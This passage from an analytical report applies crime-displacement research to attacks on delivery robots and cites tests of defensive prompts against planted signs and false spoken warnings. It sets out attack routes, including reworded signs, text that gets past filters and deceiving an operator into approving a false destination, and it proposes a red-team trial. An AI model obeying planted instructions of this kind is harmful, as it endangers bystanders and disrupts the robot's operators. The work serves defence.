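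A robot company could benefit in the same way if people could not tell which of its robots had a new defence. The drawback is that offenders may still attack the protected robots, wasting the robots' time and their own. Thieves went on stealing car radios that would not work without a security code, because they did not know which radios had one. Manufacturers solved this by adding a blinking light to show which radios were protected.

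### Why a change of method is easy to miss

Most research on displacement concerns place, largely because that is the easiest form to measure. Police record where crimes occur, so an evaluator can compare the protected area with the streets around it. Among the observations that looked for each kind of movement, Guerette and Bowers found that crime moved to another place in 23%, to another target in 33% and to another time in 36%. However, only about 14% of all observations concerned targets and 5% concerned times, so the 36% figure is based on roughly ten positive results out of 29.

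The reviewers found 49 observations about changes of method but judged most of the designs too poor to support an estimate. To detect such a change, an evaluator needs to know how offenders committed each crime before and after the measure. Police often record this badly or not at all. The evaluator also has to guess which new methods to look for.

Bowers and two colleagues studied gates that closed off the alleys behind houses. Burglars began to enter more often from the front, though not immediately, and burglary in the area still fell substantially. The researchers would have missed the change of method with a short follow-up, and if they had measured only that change, the gates would have looked like a failure.

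Researchers can also see displacement where none occurred. After London Underground modified its ticket machines to reject a crude type of false coin, a better one appeared, and officials assumed that the same people had adapted. Clarke and his colleagues later showed that the new coins turned up at different stations, which suggested that different offenders were using them. Similarly, the spread of false parking codes between New Zealand cities does not by itself show that the same offenders moved from one city to another.

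For planted signs, a switch to another method probably matters more than a move to another place. A software defence goes wherever the robot goes, so an offender gains nothing by trying the same attack on that robot in another street. Changing the method can be as easy as speaking an instruction instead of writing it. The laboratory tests of defences mostly reused a fixed set of attacks, so they cannot measure whether offenders would switch methods.

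### Measuring how much moved

Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson devised a measure of displacement between places called the weighted displacement quotient:

WDQ = (B1/C1 − B0/C0) ÷ (A1/C1 − A0/C0)

A is the number of crimes in the protected area, B the number in a buffer area around it, and C the number in a control area too far away to be affected. The figures 0 and 1 mark the periods before and after the measure began. Dividing by C removes changes that affected the whole region.

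Suppose that crimes in the protected area fall from 100 to 60, those in the buffer rise from 50 to 60, and those in the control area stay at 200. The numerator is 60/200 − 50/200 = 0.05, and the denominator is 60/200 − 100/200 = −0.20. The quotient is −0.25, so the rise in the buffer offset a quarter of the reduction in the protected area. The protected area had 40 fewer crimes and the buffer had 10 more, for a net reduction of 30.

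A quotient of −1 would mean that all the prevented crime had moved to the buffer, and a lower one would mean that the measure had made matters worse overall. A positive quotient indicates diffusion of benefits. If crimes in the buffer had fallen from 50 to 40, the quotient would have been +0.25.

The result depends heavily on the control area. If crimes there had risen from 200 to 240, the numerator would be 60/240 − 50/200 = 0, and the same ten extra crimes in the buffer would count as part of a general rise. If crimes occur independently, the ten extra crimes could also easily be due to chance, since a difference of ten between two counts of about 55 is roughly one standard deviation. The quotient is useful only if crime fell in the protected area, and it gives a broken window the same weight as an assault.

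The same arithmetic can measure a change in the attackers' method if B stands for another kind of attack on the same robots. An evaluator would then count cones, spoken warnings and blocked paths as well as signs. No operator is known to publish such counts.

### Steering locks in West Germany and Britain

West Germany and Britain took different approaches to introducing steering column locks, which prevent anyone from steering a parked car without its key. In July 1961 West Germany required an anti-theft device on new cars and on all but the slowest new motorcycles, and manufacturers chose the steering lock. Owners of vehicles already on the road had until the end of June 1962 to fit one. The British government negotiated a voluntary agreement that covered only new cars, starting with new models in 1970 and extending to all new cars in 1971.

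Webb's *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* reports that West German motor vehicle thefts were 20% lower in 1963 than in 1960. Older accounts give a fall of 63% for cars, but Webb explains that this is a mistake, because the statistics included motorcycles before 1963 but not afterwards. There are no separate figures for cars from before the steering-lock law, so the law's immediate effect on car theft is unknown. The theft rate for vehicles with four or more wheels continued to fall through the 1970s.

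Thefts of mopeds and motorcycles rose sharply over the same period and made up 70% of all West German vehicle thefts by 1980. The law exempted many mopeds because they were too slow, so thieves may have turned to them when cars became difficult to steal. But the locks also worked less well on motorcycles, since a thief could force the handlebars or lift the front wheel and push the machine away. When the helmet law later made motorcycles harder to steal, thieves did not return to cars in large numbers. Clarke attributes this to novices having nobody to teach them how to steal a car, since every car had been protected at almost the same time.

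In Britain, steering column locks protected the new cars that had them but did not reduce total thefts, because thieves could still take older cars. Mayhew, Clarke and Hough (1980), in *Steering Column Locks and Car Theft*, sampled thefts recorded at 23 London police stations. New cars fell from 20.9% of the cars taken in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973. The risk to older cars nearly doubled, and national vehicle thefts rose by 42%. If thefts in London rose at the national rate, thefts of new cars fell by about two-thirds and thefts of older ones rose by about 70%.

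Only 37% of London's cars had a steering lock in 1973. As that share grew, the national record on car theft improved, though less than West Germany's. Between 1980 and 1990 the rate of theft from vehicles doubled, while the rate of theft of vehicles rose by about a fifth. A growing share of stolen cars was never recovered, which suggests that the locks had deterred people who took cars to get home more than people who stole them to sell.

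Electronic immobilisers, which prevent the engine from starting without the right key, later produced a similar pattern. A Home Office study summarised by Russell Webster compared countries that adopted them at different speeds. Immobilisers had little effect at first because thieves switched to older cars, but theft fell steeply once most cars had one. Farrell and Brown (2015) add that joyriding fell sooner and further than theft for resale, and adolescent offending fell disproportionately. Attempted thefts fell later than completed ones, apparently because offenders tried a few more times before giving up.

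A robot company can update its whole fleet within days, which is closer to the West German approach than the British one. But its competitors may not follow, and their robots would then be as exposed as the older cars were. Suppose 100 robots work in a district, each is attacked once a year, and half of the attacks that a defence blocks move to unprotected robots. If 60 robots have the defence, total attacks fall from 100 to 70, but the other 40 robots suffer an average of 1.75 each. If 90 have it, the total falls to 55, but the other ten suffer an average of 5.5 each. In practice, a smaller share of the blocked attacks would probably move in the second case, because attackers would have trouble finding an unprotected robot.

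The same defence can leave some robots much easier to attack than others. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tested simple defences against instructions placed in images. One defensive prompt reduced the attack success rate on Gemini 3.1 Pro from 85% to 18% but left the rate on GPT-5.5 almost unchanged at 46%. When the image's resolution was halved and the image enlarged again, the rate was 4% on GPT-5.5 and 57% on Gemini. An industry rule that every robot must have "a defence against prompt injection" could therefore leave some robots as obviously easier targets. The tests did not involve robots or attackers who adapted to the defences, so the gaps could widen or narrow in use.

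### Card fraud after chip and PIN

Card fraud shows more clearly how offenders change their methods. In 2004, British banks began to replace signatures with a chip and a four-digit PIN. PINs became compulsory in February 2006 in shops that had the equipment, according to Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN hits credit card fraud says APACS*. The table combines figures from the industry body APACS, which Electronic Payments International published, with later ones from UK Finance (2026). The amounts are in millions of pounds, not adjusted for inflation.

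| Type of card fraud | 2004 | 2006 | 2008 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote purchase (online, phone or post) | 150.8 | 212.7 | 328.4 | 423.5 |
| Counterfeit card | 129.7 | 98.6 | 169.8 | 4.7 |
| Lost or stolen card | 114.4 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 109.8 |
| Card stolen in the post | 72.9 | 15.4 | 10.2 | 2.8 |
| Identity theft | 36.9 | 31.9 | 47.4 | 54.0 |
| Total | 504.8 | 427.0 | 609.9 | 594.9 |

The chip reduced the frauds it was meant to prevent. Losses from stolen cards, including those taken in the post, fell by £123 million between 2004 and 2008. But losses from remote purchase fraud rose by almost £178 million over the same period, and total losses also rose.

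Criminals also got round the chip by copying the magnetic stripe that British cards still had. American Banker's *Losses Mount As Fraudsters Evade UK Chip Card Protections* explains that the copies worked in countries that had not yet adopted chips. ITPro's *Card fraud abroad up claims APACS* reports that losses abroad rose by £90.5 million in 2007. That was about 84% of the increase in all card fraud that year.

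Displacement does not explain the whole rise in remote fraud. Online shopping grew by 524% between 2001 and 2008, from £6.6 billion to £41.2 billion, while remote fraud grew by 243%. Fraud per pound spent online therefore fell by roughly 45%, if we can ignore that remote fraud also includes phone and postal orders. Some of the new fraud would have occurred without the chip, but no similar country that kept signatures provides a control for calculating how much.

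The movement abroad did not last. Losses on counterfeit cards fell by 97% from their 2008 level as other countries adopted chips, and UK Finance credits the technology. Remote fraud has persisted, making up 71% of card losses in 2025. Banks responded with one-time passcodes that customers must enter to approve a purchase, but criminals now trick customers into revealing the codes.

The passcodes did reduce the average loss in a remote purchase case, which fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025. But the number of cases more than doubled, from 1.4 million to 3.2 million, so total losses hardly changed. If the same happened with robots, limiting what each robot could spend would reduce the damage from one attack but not necessarily the total. However, repeating an attack on a physical robot takes more effort than entering another stolen card number.

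If a robot accepts a new destination only from an authorised operator, an attacker with enough to gain may try to deceive the operator, just as fraudsters went from copying cards to telephoning customers. A false message that a hospital ward has closed might persuade the operator to approve a change that the robot's software would have rejected.

### False warnings that keep a robot stopped

False warnings are a simpler option for an offender who only wants to cause delay, because robots have to stop for danger. Chepuri and Srivastava include repeated false warnings among the attacks that defeat a robot's mission without causing physical danger. Their authorisation gate offers little protection against them because it normally lets a robot stop.

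Steinberg and Gal's experiment with spoken warnings shows how a defence can change an attack's effect without ending the disruption. They counted hard stops separately from two other responses: sending a false alert to a person, and repeatedly acknowledging the warning without continuing the task. The table gives results for the five most effective warnings. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how much of the reduction in stops was offset by other disruption.

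| Model and defensive prompt | Hard stops | Other disruption | Share that came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano, check the reasoning step by step | 70.4% to 14.2% | 0% to 0% | None |
| GPT-5-Nano, distrust all audio | 70.4% to 1.7% | 0% to 25.0% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, require three signals within five seconds | 71.0% to 0% | 6.0% to 39.0% | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, become cautious instead of stopping | 71.0% to 12.0% | 6.0% to 41.0% | 59% |
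| Qwen3-VL, distrust all audio | 84.0% to 10.0% | 12.0% to 88.0% | 103% |

The same warnings had a different effect, but the attacker did nothing new, so this is not displacement in the usual sense. For an attacker who wants a robot to waste time, however, a robot that keeps acknowledging an alarm may be as good as one that stops. The last column also overstates the attack's effect, especially for Qwen3-VL, because some of this behaviour occurred without a false warning.

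Results were similar in four-turn conversations. The prompt to distrust all audio kept hard stops to between 0% and 16.5% of attacked turns, depending on the model, but some form of disruption still occurred in 31% to 79% of them. Steinberg and Gal recommend defences outside the language model, such as a separate safety classifier or hardware interlocks, but did not test any.

False alerts to staff could be the most harmful outcome, because people who are used to them may ignore a real warning. A protester who triggers false alerts could therefore make a robot more dangerous to bystanders, which would be malign displacement even if the protester meant only to delay deliveries.

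A robot cannot safely ignore every warning from a stranger, but its operator can limit how much time a false one wastes. Suppose a sign with a false warning stops 40 robots, and each waits 15 minutes for a person to restart it. The fleet loses ten hours. If an employee instead checks the first robot's camera and clears the warning for the others, the first robot still loses 15 minutes, but the other 39 only slow down and lose a minute each, for a total of 54 minutes. The sign would still cause a delay, but whoever put it up would gain much less from it. However, the employee might mistake a real warning for a false one and send 39 robots towards the hazard.

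### What each defence would probably do

The table below applies these findings to defences against planted signs. Every entry is an inference from the experiments, records of other crimes and offenders' likely motives. Nobody has observed how people who plant signs respond to any of these measures.

| Defence | Cost it raises | Likely new target or method | Who would probably give up |
|---|---|---|---|
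| Instruction to ignore text | More attempts to find a sign that works | Other wording, or a robot with a weaker model | Pranksters who try once |
| Second check of the plan | Rehearsal against both checks | False claims about safety | Untrained strangers |
| Filter for suspicious text | Skill and rehearsal | Text that looks harmless to the filter | Untrained strangers |
| Masking all text | Skill in evading text detection | Speech, cones or blocking the path | Anyone who needs a written order to work |
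| Digitally signed instructions | Access to a key | Deceiving staff or stealing a device | Most strangers |
| Comparison with maps and sensors | A convincing physical scene | Claims that no sensor can check | People with only paper and a pen |
| Check of each action against the mission | An authorised person's approval | False warnings, or deceiving the operator | Thieves and fraudsters without inside help |
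| Inspection and quick removal | Repeated visits | Other places and times, or signs shown briefly | Fraudsters with small gains per robot |
| Spending caps and locked compartments | More successes for the same gain | Many small thefts, force, or parcels on doorsteps | Fraudsters and most thieves |
| Quick replies to complaints | None, since it reduces the motive | Probably none | Shopkeepers and irritated residents |

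The first four defences are the most likely to move attacks when only some robots have them. The robot remains as valuable to the offender as before, and the offender may avoid the added difficulty by targeting another model or rewording the sign. These defences should become more effective as more fleets adopt them, as happened with immobilisers. Even a weak filter could prevent a fair share of casual attempts, because a prankster who has brought only one sign may well give up when the robot rolls past it.

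Checking each action against the mission should stop more attacks by people who need the robot to do something specific. A thief would have to deceive an employee or break the robot open to get a parcel out of a locked compartment, and both are riskier than leaving a sign on a wall. Some thieves would take that risk, but many would find it easier to steal an unattended parcel, so the robot company's defence would shift those thefts onto people who receive parcels at home.

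Insiders are harder to discourage. An employee who can approve missions does not need a planted sign, and one who cannot may know which colleague approves requests without reading them. A log of who approved each change would probably deter insiders more than any filter.

Committed protesters would probably change their methods whatever the operator did to the software. It could still be an improvement if they stood in the robots' way instead of planting signs, but the displacement would be malign if frustration led them to smash the robots. Operators therefore have a reason to combine technical defences with measures that address the protesters' grievance.

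Inspection alone would mostly change where and when an attack happens, because a sign is easy to put up somewhere else. But it would complement a software defence well, because the software would increase the number of robots that must pass a sign before one obeys it, and inspection would reduce the number that pass.

### A trial that could test these verdicts

A conventional trial on public streets would fail at present. No attacks have been recorded outside research, so the count would be zero in both the protected and unprotected areas. Researchers would first have to invite people to attack robots on a closed site, with no bystanders and with limits on the robots' speed and force.

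Researchers could recruit untrained volunteers and security specialists and ask each to redirect a robot, delay it or obtain its cargo. They would randomly assign each participant to a robot with or without a particular defence. Participants could use signs, speech, obstacles or messages to the operator, and would earn money if they succeeded. They could also leave at any time with a smaller guaranteed sum, which would show who gives up. The researchers would record the methods but would not publish any sign that worked.

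Randomly assigned groups make a separate control area unnecessary. The share of prevented attacks that returned by another method would be

M = (O1 − O0) ÷ (S0 − S1)

where S is the number of participants who succeed with a sign, O is the number who succeed in another way, and 0 and 1 stand for the unprotected and protected groups. Suppose that each group has 100 people. Successes with signs are 40 in the unprotected group and 8 in the protected one, while successes by other methods are 10 and 26. Then M = 16 ÷ 32, and half of the prevented attacks have returned.

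A trial of that size would have a reasonable chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 26% in the use of other methods, since about 87 people in each group would give 80% power. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% with the same power would take about 680 in each group. If a small trial found no displacement, that would therefore be only weak evidence that none had occurred.

The researchers would also need to measure the defence's drawbacks. Chepuri and Srivastava recommend recording separately whether an action is safe, whether it is authorised and whether the robot completes useful work. Otherwise a system could appear secure only because it keeps the robot stopped. Each robot should meet some real hazards and truthful signs during the trial, so that a defence that makes it ignore real warnings does not count as a success.

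Paid volunteers do not face arrest, and their reasons for leaving may differ from those of a real thief or protester. The trial would be better at showing which alternatives are easy than at predicting how many people would use them. If attacks begin to appear in public, operators could measure how many people use the alternatives by introducing a defence in randomly chosen districts over a year or more. They would need to log every kind of interference from the start, including in neighbouring districts and, if competitors agree, against their robots too.
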